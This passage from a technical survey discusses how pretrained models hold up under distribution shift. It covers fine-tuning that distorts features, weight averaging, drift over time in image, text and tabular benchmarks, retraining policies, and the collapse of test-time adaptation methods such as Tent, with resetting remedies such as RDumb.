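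Suppose an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is x₁ + x₂. The model computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by a head weight v. Pretraining has produced a perfect feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so v = 1 would solve the task. The new head starts at v = 0, and x₂ is zero in all the fine-tuning data.

1. The model's output is 0, which is too low, so training raises v.
2. Once v is above zero, a larger b₁ also reduces the error. Training changes each b in proportion to error × v × x, so b₁ rises too. But b₂ stays at 1, because x₂ is always zero.
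3. Training ends when v × b₁ = 1. If the steps are very small, this happens at b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79.
4. The model is now right on everything that resembles the fine-tuning data. When x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, though, it outputs v × b₂ ≈ 0.79 instead of 1.

If only the head can change, v rises to exactly 1 and the model is right everywhere. The damage depends on where the head starts. If v started at 2, full fine-tuning would end with an output of about 1.82 on the new input.

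Kumar and colleagues proved that, for linear networks with perfect pretrained features and a large shift, full fine-tuning from a random head has some out-of-distribution error at every moment of training, so stopping early does not avoid it. Training only the head eventually brings this error to zero. But when the pretrained features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better on data like the fine-tuning set, because it can correct the features.

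Their experiments covered ten shifts, using CLIP and other pretrained networks. Training all layers gave an average accuracy of 85.1% in-distribution and 59.3% out-of-distribution. Training only the last layer gave 82.9% and 66.2%. The out-of-distribution results varied a good deal between datasets:

| Shift | All layers | Last layer only | Last layer first, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings (DomainNet) | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
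| Satellite images of North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, a different set of small photographs | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Average of all ten | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat last-layer training only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, the two sets that most closely resemble the original data. This fits the theory, which predicts that full fine-tuning does harm only when the shift is large and the pretrained features are good.

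The evidence that distortion is the mechanism is a bit weaker. In one animal-classification dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution pictures by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution pictures by 0.0167. This difference is in the predicted direction but small. Also as expected, early stopping did not close the gap between full fine-tuning and last-layer training. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution test data to choose when to stop, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for last-layer training tuned the same way.

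### Training the last layer first, and averaging weights

One remedy that follows from the theory is to train the last layer alone until it fits, then fine-tune everything. In the small case above, v would already be 1 when full fine-tuning began, so the error would be zero and no parameters would change. In the animal dataset, this procedure changed the features about one-twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. It had the best average accuracy under shift (last column of the table) and the best average in-distribution accuracy, 85.7%, for about the same amount of computation.

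Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a different remedy, called WiSE-FT. They fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and then average its weights with those of the original:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, and α for the share given to the fine-tuned model. The result is a single network that costs no more to run. For a large CLIP model with α = 0.5, they found:

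| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned, last layer only | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of original and last-layer model | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| Average of original and all-layers model | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the ImageNet score by 9.6 points but lowered the score under shift by 4.8. Averaging more than recovered that loss and also slightly improved the ImageNet score. Training only the last layer lowered the score under shift by 0.8 points even though it left the features unchanged, so feature distortion can't be the only cause of the losses. A head trained only on ImageNet photographs may also come to rely on cues that are less useful elsewhere.

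Wortsman and colleagues suggest that averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works because the fine-tuned network started from the original one, and accuracy stays high all the way along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a network no better than guessing. The original and fine-tuned models also make different mistakes. In the simpler case where only the last layer changes, the original model is more confident under distribution shift and the fine-tuned one is more confident on ImageNet, so the combined model's predictions tend to follow those of whichever is more reliable.

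Their experiments also show that in-distribution accuracy can be a poor guide for choosing models. Two fine-tuning runs that differed only in learning rate, the size of each training step, were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart under shift. Kumar and colleagues likewise found no correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across their experiments. The accuracy line therefore predicts accuracy under shift well for networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, but poorly for different ways of fine-tuning the same pretrained model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied only shifts where the line for networks trained from scratch fits well, which makes their measurements cleaner, but it is unclear how far their conclusions extend to other shifts.

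Averaging also has limits. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) proposes another way to fine-tune CLIP and reports that an equal average was no longer close to the best choice for the resulting model. This may be because the model's weights had moved too far from the original ones. Averaging also requires the original model to have some ability at the task. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that zero-shot CLIP scored about 50% on Camelyon, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue slides. That is close to guessing on a yes-or-no question, so the original weights have little to contribute.

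Fine-tuning reduces CLIP's robustness but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. *Interpreting CLIP* found that CLIP models kept a significant part of their effective robustness after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. How much a model keeps depends on the training settings, and developers can only measure this by testing on shifted data. These findings apply to fine-tuning on labelled examples. A later section covers fine-tuning by reward, which changes a model differently.

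### Newer tests of image models

The benchmarks described so far treat a shift as present or absent, whereas *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) varies its severity. It uses an image generator to produce 14 shifts, including snow, fog and cartoon style, at five levels of severity, and tests more than 40 classifiers. The main score is the rise in a model's error as the shift grows, divided by the rise for AlexNet, an early neural network, so lower is better.

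One of their comparisons concerns self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts. All the networks in the following table had the same basic architecture:

| Training | Relative error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Labelled ImageNet, plain recipe | 0.926 |
| Labelled pretraining on a larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.722 |
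| Self-supervised on ImageNet, then fine-tuned: MAE | 0.732 |
| Self-supervised on ImageNet, then fine-tuned: MoCo v3 | 0.669 |
| Self-supervised on ImageNet, then fine-tuned: DINO | 0.636 |
| Labelled ImageNet, newer recipe (DeiT3) | 0.610 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining improves robustness more than extra labelled data does. That holds for two of the three self-supervised methods compared, but the third, MAE, did slightly worse than labelled pretraining on the larger dataset. DeiT3, which used ordinary labels and a better training recipe, beat all of them, so part of the apparent benefit of self-supervision may come from comparing it with an outdated baseline.

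The result does not necessarily contradict Fang and colleagues' finding that self-supervised networks trained only on ImageNet had almost no effective robustness, because the two studies tested different methods and measured different things. A network can lose less accuracy than AlexNet under changed conditions and still do no better there than its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

In CNS-Bench, model rankings also changed with the severity of the shift, which an average over all levels would not show. When pictures were altered to look like paintings, the standard supervised network did better than the models it was compared with if the shift was mild, but worse if it was strong.

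The most recent evaluation of fine-tuned models, John and Behmanush's *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026), adds little on this point. They fine-tuned three fairly small pretrained networks on four simple image datasets, then added random noise or tiny changes computed to cause errors. Accuracy fell sharply. ResNet-50, for example, dropped from 92% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures to between 40% and 51% under random noise, depending on the noise's strength. But they did not compare these networks with ones trained from scratch, so the drop cannot be attributed to either pretraining or fine-tuning. Artificial noise is also a poor stand-in for natural change, as Wortsman and colleagues note that defences against artificial shifts do not typically help with many natural ones.

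### Satellite images, wildlife and airflow

Strong results on ImageNet and its variants carry over only partly to practical datasets. Zero-shot CLIP did well on sketches and paintings but scored below 30% on two benchmarks, one of satellite images and one of wildlife photographs. Weight averaging still improved on ordinary fine-tuning there, raising scores under shift by 3.5 points on the satellite images and 6.2 on the wildlife photographs, while lowering scores on the original distribution by at most 0.3 points. But while better fine-tuning can preserve what a model gained from pretraining, it can't make up for what pretraining didn't cover. In Kumar and colleagues' satellite experiment, the best method classified only 36.8% of images from Africa and Europe correctly after training on North America.

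Physics simulation offers a cleaner test because researchers can change one part of the problem at a time. Engineers train neural networks to imitate slow simulations of air flowing around a wing. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) pretrained such a network on 254,909 simulated flows around one family of wing shapes. They then tested it on a second family, once with the same turbulence model and once with an added model of how smooth flow turns turbulent. Wind speeds, angles and other operating conditions covered the same ranges throughout.

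Before any further training, the pretrained network had almost no robustness to the change of shape. Its average error in predicting lift was 88% of the average lift in the first case and 94% in the second, so predicting zero lift every time would have been almost as accurate. But pretraining greatly reduced the amount of new data needed to adapt. After training on 1,000 new simulations under the same physics, the pretrained network was as accurate as one trained from scratch on about 3,250.

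| New simulations for the pretrained network | Data saved, new shapes only | Data saved, new shapes and new physics |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.25 times | 2.58 times |
| 5,000 | 1.56 times | 1.86 times |
| 10,000 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |

(The figures show how many times as much data a fresh network needed for the same accuracy.)

The benefit of pretraining shrank as new data accumulated, as expected from the earlier discussion of negative transfer, but here pretraining never became harmful. With little new data, it helped more when the physics stayed the same, but with more data it helped more when the physics had changed, perhaps because that task is harder and a network trained from scratch takes longer to catch up. The size of the shift alone therefore does not determine how much pretraining helps. Pochinapeddi and colleagues used only one network design for these comparisons, and the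 pattern might differ for others.

They also froze the pretrained network and trained only an added module that increased the parameter count by 5%. This achieved 83% of the improvement that full fine-tuning made over training from scratch. The same module on a network with random weights did worse than training from scratch, so most of the benefit was already in the pretrained features.

Spreading 1,000 new simulations over many wing shapes, with about one operating condition each, gave lower errors than covering many conditions for a few shapes. When the physics was unchanged, this also raised the saving from 3.3 to 4.0 times, presumably because the network had already learned how flow varies with operating conditions and mainly lacked examples of the new shapes. When the physics had changed, the saving rose only from 2.6 to 2.7 times.

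## Do pretrained models hold up better as data drift over time?

Most of the shifts described so far are jumps from one fixed set of conditions to another, such as from photographs to sketches, but change over time is often gradual. Fraudsters vary their methods and reviewers pick up new slang, so a model that worked well at launch can get a little worse each month. Measuring this decline requires tests that keep the data in the order it arrived, but the most common way of testing models ignores that order.

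### Why a random split hides drift

Developers usually hold back a random sample of their data for testing. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces the BeyondArena benchmark, explains when this is appropriate using an example of two people with the same transaction records. Alice wants to identify past fraud, while Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. A random split suits Alice because the transactions she has to classify come from the same period as the ones with known answers, and a split by date would make her model look worse than it is. Bob's model will meet only transactions newer than its training data, so he has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. If he split the data at random, a scam that began in May would appear in both the training and test data, and the model could pass the test by recognising a scam that it would have missed in real use.

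Many older datasets can't be used for Bob's test because they lack the timestamps needed to split them by date. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of industrial data tables, reports that 53 existing datasets may contain drift because they span a period of time, but only 15 have timestamps that allow such a split.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled five datasets that do have dates. They trained models on the earlier years and compared their scores on held-back data from those years with their scores on later ones:

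| Task | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of the person in a yearbook portrait | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Subject of a research paper, from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

(AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 50%.)

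Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the drops in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores. The headline and title models started from DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, and still lost 9 and 8 points. This shows that pretraining does not prevent decay, but without a comparison to models that had no pretraining, it does not show whether pretraining reduces it. Yao and colleagues also tried 12 alternatives to ordinary training, including several designed to find features that stay stable, but none consistently beat it.

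### Temporal drift matrices

A single split by date gives a result that depends on the date. Holzinger and Colletti instead train a version of each model up to every possible cutoff and test each version on every period. The scores form a grid, the temporal drift matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is the score on period j of a model trained on all data up to period i. An invented example with three periods:

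| Trained up to | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Period 2 | 88% | 92% | 84% |
| Period 3 | 86% | 90% | 94% |

The diagonal cells show accuracy on held-back data from the last training period and average 92%. The cells to the right of the diagonal (80%, 70% and 84%) show accuracy on data from later periods and average 78%. Decay is the difference between the two averages, here 14 points.

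Holzinger and Colletti built such matrices for three datasets:

- **Yearbook** contains 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which the model has to classify as male or female.
- **Amazon Reviews** is a sample of 300,000 product reviews from 2014 to 2023. The model predicts the star rating from the text.
- **arXiv** contains research papers from 2000 to 2025. The model assigns them to seven subjects from their titles and abstracts.

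For the portraits, they compared 12 networks trained on the portraits alone with nine pretrained image encoders, including CLIP. They froze the encoders and trained only a final layer. Some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy at the cutoff | Accuracy on later years | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 |
| Large residual network | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 |
| Frozen ConvNeXt (best encoder on later years) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 |
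| Frozen CLIP | 73.2% | 64.1% | 9.1 |
| Frozen DINOv3 (slowest decay of the encoders) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 |
| Small plain network, no pretraining | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 |

The frozen pretrained encoders performed worse at first, but their performance declined more slowly. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to a trade-off between precise features and lasting ones. Convolutional networks build their features from small patches of the image, and the pixels that most influenced one such network became concentrated around the eyes as the training period grew. Such precise cues separate the classes very well in the training years but lose their meaning as styles and picture quality change. Pretrained encoders rely on coarser features that stay useful for longer.

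Slow decay is a poor reason to choose a frozen encoder, though, because the best convolutional network was still at least 8 points more accurate on later years than any of the encoders. Slow decay also isn't specific to pretraining, since the small plain network decayed slowest of all. It is partly a result of low starting accuracy. Guessing gets 50%, so a model that starts at 66% can lose only 16 points before it does no better than guessing. The large convolutional network kept 68% of its initial margin over guessing, and the encoders kept between 50% and 69% of theirs.

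The result also depends on the training cutoff. Among models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost more on average (21.4 points) than the convolutional networks (16.7). Models trained up to 1978 mostly did better on later years than on 1978 itself, apparently because portraits from that year are hard to classify. The measured decay therefore reflects both ageing and differences in difficulty between years. Early cutoffs also have more future years to test on, so the earliest quarter of the cutoffs accounts for about 44% of the future cells, and models with little training data have a large influence on the averages.

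The text results compare different uses of pretrained features, because even the networks trained on the reviews took their input from RoBERTa, a frozen language model. The score for reviews is a squared error that weights each star rating equally, so lower is better. The error of a small Transformer network on top of RoBERTa rose from 0.686 to 0.776 on later reviews. A simple final layer on DeBERTa-v3, another frozen encoder, decayed most slowly in the study but was less accurate throughout, with its error rising from 0.806 to 0.849. Simpler models could do better on later reviews when the training data covered only a short period. Among models that had seen only the first half of 2014, networks that read word by word averaged an error of 1.101 on later reviews, compared with 0.993 for simple ones that ignore word order.

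On the research papers, most models started at an AUC of about 97% or 98% and lost around 3 points. DeBERTa-v3, which held up best over time on reviews, was one of the two worst here, losing 6.5 points. A pretrained encoder's stability seems to depend as much on the task as on the encoder.

Holzinger and Colletti attribute the small losses on papers to RoBERTa's pretraining, which had already covered the vocabulary of later years. This also weakens the test, because even a model with a 2008 cutoff uses a 2019 encoder whose pretraining included text that did not exist in 2008. The study kept the encoders' weights fixed, so it did not test fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would probably raise the starting accuracy, but it might well speed up the decay too, because it can distort pretrained features.

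### How the choice of validation data changes the rankings

Banks, insurers and online shops keep most of their records in tables, but researchers were late to pretrain models on this kind of data. The first results on *TabReD*, which splits eight such datasets by date, therefore compared only models trained from scratch. Methods that look up similar past cases had done very well on random splits but did much worse when the data was split by date. Plain neural networks and TabM, a neural network that combines many predictions, held up better.

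Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, traced part of this to the training procedure. Developers set aside some of the training data as a validation set, which they use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The benchmark used the most recent data for this, so the models never learned from the examples closest to the test period. Cai and Ye left the test data alone and changed only the validation set. Choosing it at random raised scores by an average of 2.17%. Taking it from the oldest data, so that training could run right up to the test period, raised them by 2.18% and gave much steadier results. (A random validation set does not bring back Bob's mistake, because every test example still comes after the training data.)

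In controlled comparisons of three models, removing the gap between training and test data improved performance by 1.62%. Using a validation set about as far from the training data as the test set improved it by another 0.59%. The look-up methods gained most from fresher data, presumably because outdated cases directly distort their predictions.

The order of the leading models also changed. TabM ranked first with the original procedure and with random validation data, but CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, ranked first with Cai and Ye's split. In *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, Cai and Ye (2025) then added a component that rescales each input according to the date, since a salary that was high ten years ago may be average now. This addition moved TabM back ahead of CatBoost, with an average rank of 3.5 against 4.4. When a new model leads by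 only a percentage point, its lead can easily depend on the procedure.

### Pretrained models for tables

A pretrained tabular model such as TabPFN learns from a very large number of tables, many of them synthetic. A developer then gives it labelled rows from the new task along with the unlabelled rows, and the model predicts the missing labels without any change to its weights.

*Beyond IID* compared three pretrained models with eight conventional ones on 142 datasets, which the researchers selected by hand from 1,128. They tuned the conventional models (mostly decision-tree ensembles and neural networks) for each dataset but ran the pretrained ones with default settings and no fine-tuning. A pretrained model was clearly best on half of the datasets and level with the best conventional model on another fifth.

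On average, however, the pretrained models trailed on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on splits by date. They also trailed on splits by group, where all the rows from one hospital or customer go into either the training set or the test set, so the model is tested only on groups it has never seen.

Dataset size seems to explain much of the pretrained models' weaker performance on data split by date. Of the datasets split by date, 57% have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest. In a regression that included both size and type of split, only large size and splits by group predicted a significantly worse rank. Below 100,000 rows, pretrained models were competitive on temporal data. But the percentages imply that only about ten temporal datasets were below that limit, and a regression on so few could easily miss a moderate effect of drift.

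The result on large tables is more solid. Two of the pretrained models did not run on these tables, so the researchers gave both models the score of an untuned random forest, which could have exaggerated the gap. But TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3, a newer model added for this check, did run and also fell far behind.

Four of the researchers are affiliated with Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, and two others helped develop TabICLv2. Their findings about large tables and unseen groups are more convincing than the argument that drift is not the problem, because those findings are unfavorable to their own models.

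A later test, *TabDivER* (2026), is somewhat more favourable to pretrained models. Gu, Liu and colleagues ran four of them on six of the eight *TabReD* datasets, leaving out two with too many columns. On the classification tasks, the pretrained model LimiX was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 85.3% for LightGBM and 84.9% for XGBoost, two widely used tree-based methods. TabICL reached 86.0%, while TabPFN-v2 (84.4%) and TabDPT (84.6%) were slightly behind both tree-based methods.

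TabDPT selects the past rows most similar to each new case, but under drift the correct answer for such rows may have changed. Selecting more varied rows raised TabDPT's accuracy to 85.9% but slightly lowered that of LimiX and TabICL.

Scores like these do not show whether the pretrained models lost less to drift or simply started higher. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) found that all nine pretrained models lost accuracy under shifts between regions, income groups and label frequencies. The better models led because they started higher, with no sign of extra effective robustness.

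### Retraining on recent data

Developers can replace an ordinary model often instead of looking for one that loses accuracy slowly. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes periodic retraining, which follows a fixed schedule, from informed retraining, which happens when a drift detector reports a change. Developers can train the new model on all past data or on a sliding window of recent data. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of loan defaults, uses a three-year window, so the model for 2015 is trained on loans issued from 2012 to 2014. Choosing the window's length involves the same compromise as timing the gambler's restarts in the earlier slot-machine problem.

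Retraining slows the decline but doesn't stop it. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked fraud detectors over four successive periods using F1, a score that is high only if a detector catches most frauds and raises few false alarms. Without retraining, F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20, while the best retrained version scored 0.22 in the last period. Across the periods, retrained versions had an advantage of 6.4% to 9.5%. Not all of this advantage came from fresher data, because the version retrained on the third period also did best on the first.

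Recent data can also get too much weight. Yao and colleagues trained models year by year, so the latest years influenced them most. Compared with training on all years together, this raised accuracy on paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3% but cut it on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%.

The evidence doesn't settle whether it is better to retrain on a fixed schedule or when errors rise. *When to Retrain* (2026) limited each policy to a few retrainings on simulated data. Accuracy averaged 70.3% with scheduled retraining and 61.7% with triggered retraining after an abrupt change, and 71.2% and 61.4% after gradual change. When old conditions kept returning, triggered retraining did slightly better (60.1% against 56.0%), but the difference was not statistically reliable.

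Other studies report better results for drift detectors. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which concerns forecasts of computing capacity, retraining when drift was detected mostly gave better forecasts than monthly retraining and needed fewer updates, although forecasts for one machine were much better with the monthly schedule. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that drift-triggered and periodic retraining worked about equally well for malware classification, and that periodic retraining was far better on average than no retraining. A fixed schedule also has the advantage that it doesn't depend on a detector catching the change.

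Holzinger and Colletti's results by cutoff are the closest to a direct comparison between retraining and pretraining. Moving the cutoff for portraits from 1944 to 1978 raised average accuracy on later years from 80.3% to 87.1% for the convolutional networks and from 67.2% to 70.6% for the frozen encoders. For reviews, moving it from early 2014 to early 2017 cut the Transformers' error from 0.967 to 0.784 and the frozen encoders' from 1.351 to 0.943. Later training helped both groups, but switching to a frozen encoder made results worse at each of these cutoffs. The gains overstate the value of recency because models with later cutoffs also have more training data and are tested on a different, shorter period. Comparing cutoffs on the same test period would remove that second difference, but the published figures average each model's results over the periods after its cutoff.

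On tabular data, removing the gap before the test period gave a gain of 1.62%, and using LimiX instead of LightGBM gave a gain of 1.4 percentage points. These gains look similar in size, but they come from different measures and partly different datasets, so they don't establish which is larger. Developers can make both changes. Updating a model like LimiX can be as simple as supplying newer labelled rows. The main difficulty is then getting the labels, which may arrive late or never.

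Pretraining could help most by reducing the labelled data needed for each update. It did so in the earlier airflow experiments, but those tested a single change rather than continuing drift.

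## What goes wrong when a deployed model keeps adapting?

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives instead of waiting for labels. This often helps at first, but after enough updates many models become less accurate than if they had never been updated.

### How a model learns from its own confidence

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed the method on which many later ones build. Tent trains a classifier to be more confident, with entropy as the measure of its uncertainty:

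H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability the model gives to class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. Tent lowers the average entropy of each incoming batch. The rationale is that confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones.

Tent adapts only the network's normalisation layers. These layers standardise each feature, x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, and then rescale it, x′ = γx̄ + β. Tent re-estimates the mean μ and the spread σ from the current batch and trains only γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters.

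Tent's early results were mostly good. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog. Tent's error on it was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for updating μ and σ alone. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar set of smaller pictures, Tent cut the error of an unadapted network from 40.8% to 14.3%. But when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

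Updating a model to lower the entropy of its predictions can strengthen wrong guesses as well as correct ones. Suppose a model sorts tissue slides by computing a score z and giving "tumour" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). One tumour slide has z = 1, so p is 73%. Lowering its entropy raises p, which strengthens a correct guess. Another tumour slide has z = −1, so p is 27%. Its entropy is the same, but lowering it pushes p towards zero, which strengthens a wrong guess. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) proves that, with two classes, entropy depends on the size of z but not its sign.

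Suppose a new scanner makes some tumours look healthy, and five of ten slides from it have tumours. Two tumour slides have z = 1 and the other eight slides have z = −1, so the model classifies seven correctly. The only adjustable parameter is an offset b, added to every score. One step of entropy minimisation with a step size of 1 changes b by the average of z · p(1 − p).

1. The eight negative scores outweigh the two positive ones, and b falls by 0.12.
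2. All ten scores are now lower. The "healthy" predictions have become more confident and the "tumour" predictions less so, which makes the next step slightly larger, at 0.13.
3. After seven steps b is below −1, and the model classifies every slide as healthy.

Average entropy has fallen from 0.58 to 0.43, so the training loss looks fine, but the number of correct answers has dropped from seven to five.

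Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, found this pattern in real tissue slides. A model from one hospital labelled 15.0% of a second hospital's images as tumours, when the true share was 50.4%. After entropy minimisation, it labelled none as tumours. At a third hospital, the model started out less biased, labelling 37.2% of images as tumours against a true 50.2%, and adaptation improved the share to 47.6%. The pattern also appears with many classes. On foggy ImageNet pictures, a network labelled 25.5% of images "geyser" before adaptation and 99.3% after.

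Their remedy weights each prediction in inverse proportion to how often the model predicts its class. Among the ten slides, each "tumour" prediction would count four times as much as each "healthy" one, so the two groups would cancel and b would not change. On the hospital data, this method averaged 96.5% accuracy (counting both classes equally), compared with 87.9% for Tent and 87.4% for no adaptation. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that it can do worse when the incoming classes really are imbalanced.

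Adaptation that helps at first can become harmful later. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found in *The Entropy Enigma* that the first updates improve accuracy by bringing a network's features for test images closer to its features for training images. After many more updates, the test features end up far from the training features.

### RDumb and the case for resetting

Early tests restarted the model for each kind of damage, so they could not reveal a slow decline. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a test called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the longest common test before it. Every image has two kinds of damage, and over successive images one fades while the other grows. They chose the severities so that an unadapted network's accuracy stays almost constant throughout a run, at about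 34%, 17% or 2%. A fall in an adapted model's accuracy therefore can't come from the images getting harder. There are 27 runs, covering three speeds of change and three orderings at each level of difficulty.

These are some of the average accuracies for ResNet-50, a standard image network:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Updating μ and σ only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
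| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA is a version of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive predictions, and EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights at each step. RDumb is ETA with a complete reset to the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images.

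Six of the eight published methods scored lower than the unadapted model in this test. EATA did not, but with a different network, a vision transformer, it scored 38.5% on the medium level, against 42.0% without adaptation. So every method did worse than the unadapted model in at least one setting, except re-estimating μ and σ, the only method that trains no weights. Several of the failing methods had been designed to prevent collapse, and ETA had looked stable on the older, shorter test.

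Resetting works because the model adapts quickly and decays more slowly. ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, so predictions are poor only briefly after a reset. The exact interval mattered little in the tuning experiments, where accuracy was 46.0% with resets every 500 steps, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000. Resetting does not always beat leaving the model unadapted. With one of nine networks on the hard level, RDumb scored 8.0%, against 9.3% for no adaptation.

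### Recurring conditions

A model that keeps adapting can get worse when the same conditions recur, as lighting does for a security camera. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, ran models through the same sequence of damaged pictures 20 times. Images of the same class tended to arrive together, as they would from a camera. On CIFAR-10-C, the error of a method called RoTTA rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 70.3% on the last, while the unadapted model's error was 43.5%. The collapsed model had merged classes with similar features, labeling nearly every animal a deer and vehicles as airplanes.

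A small simulation shows why errors lead to more errors. The learner tracks the averages of two groups of numbers, centred on 0 and 2. It assigns each new number to the group that fits better, then moves that group's average towards the number. Without added errors, the averages stay stable. When Hoang and colleagues switched 10% of the correct upper-group labels to the lower group at every step, the lower average drifted upwards until the learner assigned every number to the lower group.

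Let D be the distance between the true averages, d the distance still separating the drifting average from the other group, and ε the share of the lower group's members that really belong to the upper one. The drift continues as long as

d > D(1 − ε)

If ε stayed fixed at 10%, the average would move a tenth of the way and stop. Collapse requires ε to keep rising, which happens because more numbers end up in the wrong group as the average drifts. The analysis also implies that smaller updates slow this process.

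Hoang and colleagues built a method, PeTTA, around this result. It measures how far the features have moved from their original positions. As they move further, PeTTA makes smaller updates and pulls the weights back harder. Over the 20 passes, its average error was 22.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 60.5% on ImageNet-C, compared with 31.9% and 72.8% for RDumb. But they describe RDumb as resetting after every 1,000 images, whereas the original reset after every 1,000 batches, so the comparison may be unfair to RDumb.

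### When and where to reset

Resetting a model on a fixed schedule can interrupt it when it is doing well. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) found that about 40% of RDumb's scheduled resets were harmful in the hard version of CCC. The harmful resets lowered accuracy by an average of 11.6 percentage points, while the helpful ones raised it by 4.3. The model took an average of 214 batches to recover from a harmful reset.

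Their alternative measures how heavily each batch's predictions concentrate on a few classes, and triggers a reset when this exceeds its running average. Each reset restores only the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and covers more of them when the excess is larger. Harmful resets were almost as common as before (38%), but the loss was only 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches.

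Adding the scheme to ROID, a strong method, raised accuracy on the hard level from 12.5% to 22.2%, while adding RDumb's resets raised it to 15.4%. The gains on the easy and medium levels were only about two points. Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small held-out part of the hard level, which may have favoured the scheme there. The scheme took 0.200 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for RDumb.

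Another option is to partially reset every layer. When *RDumb++* (2026) detects drift, it replaces the current weights with an average of the current and original ones, much like the weight averaging that preserved robustness in fine-tuned CLIP models. Its full resets did best after sharp changes, while its partial resets were more stable under gradual ones.

### What remains unsolved

Many methods try to avoid collapse by using two copies of the model. A "student" learns from the predictions of a "teacher", and the teacher's weights are a slow average of the student's:

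teacher = β · (old teacher) + (1 − β) · student

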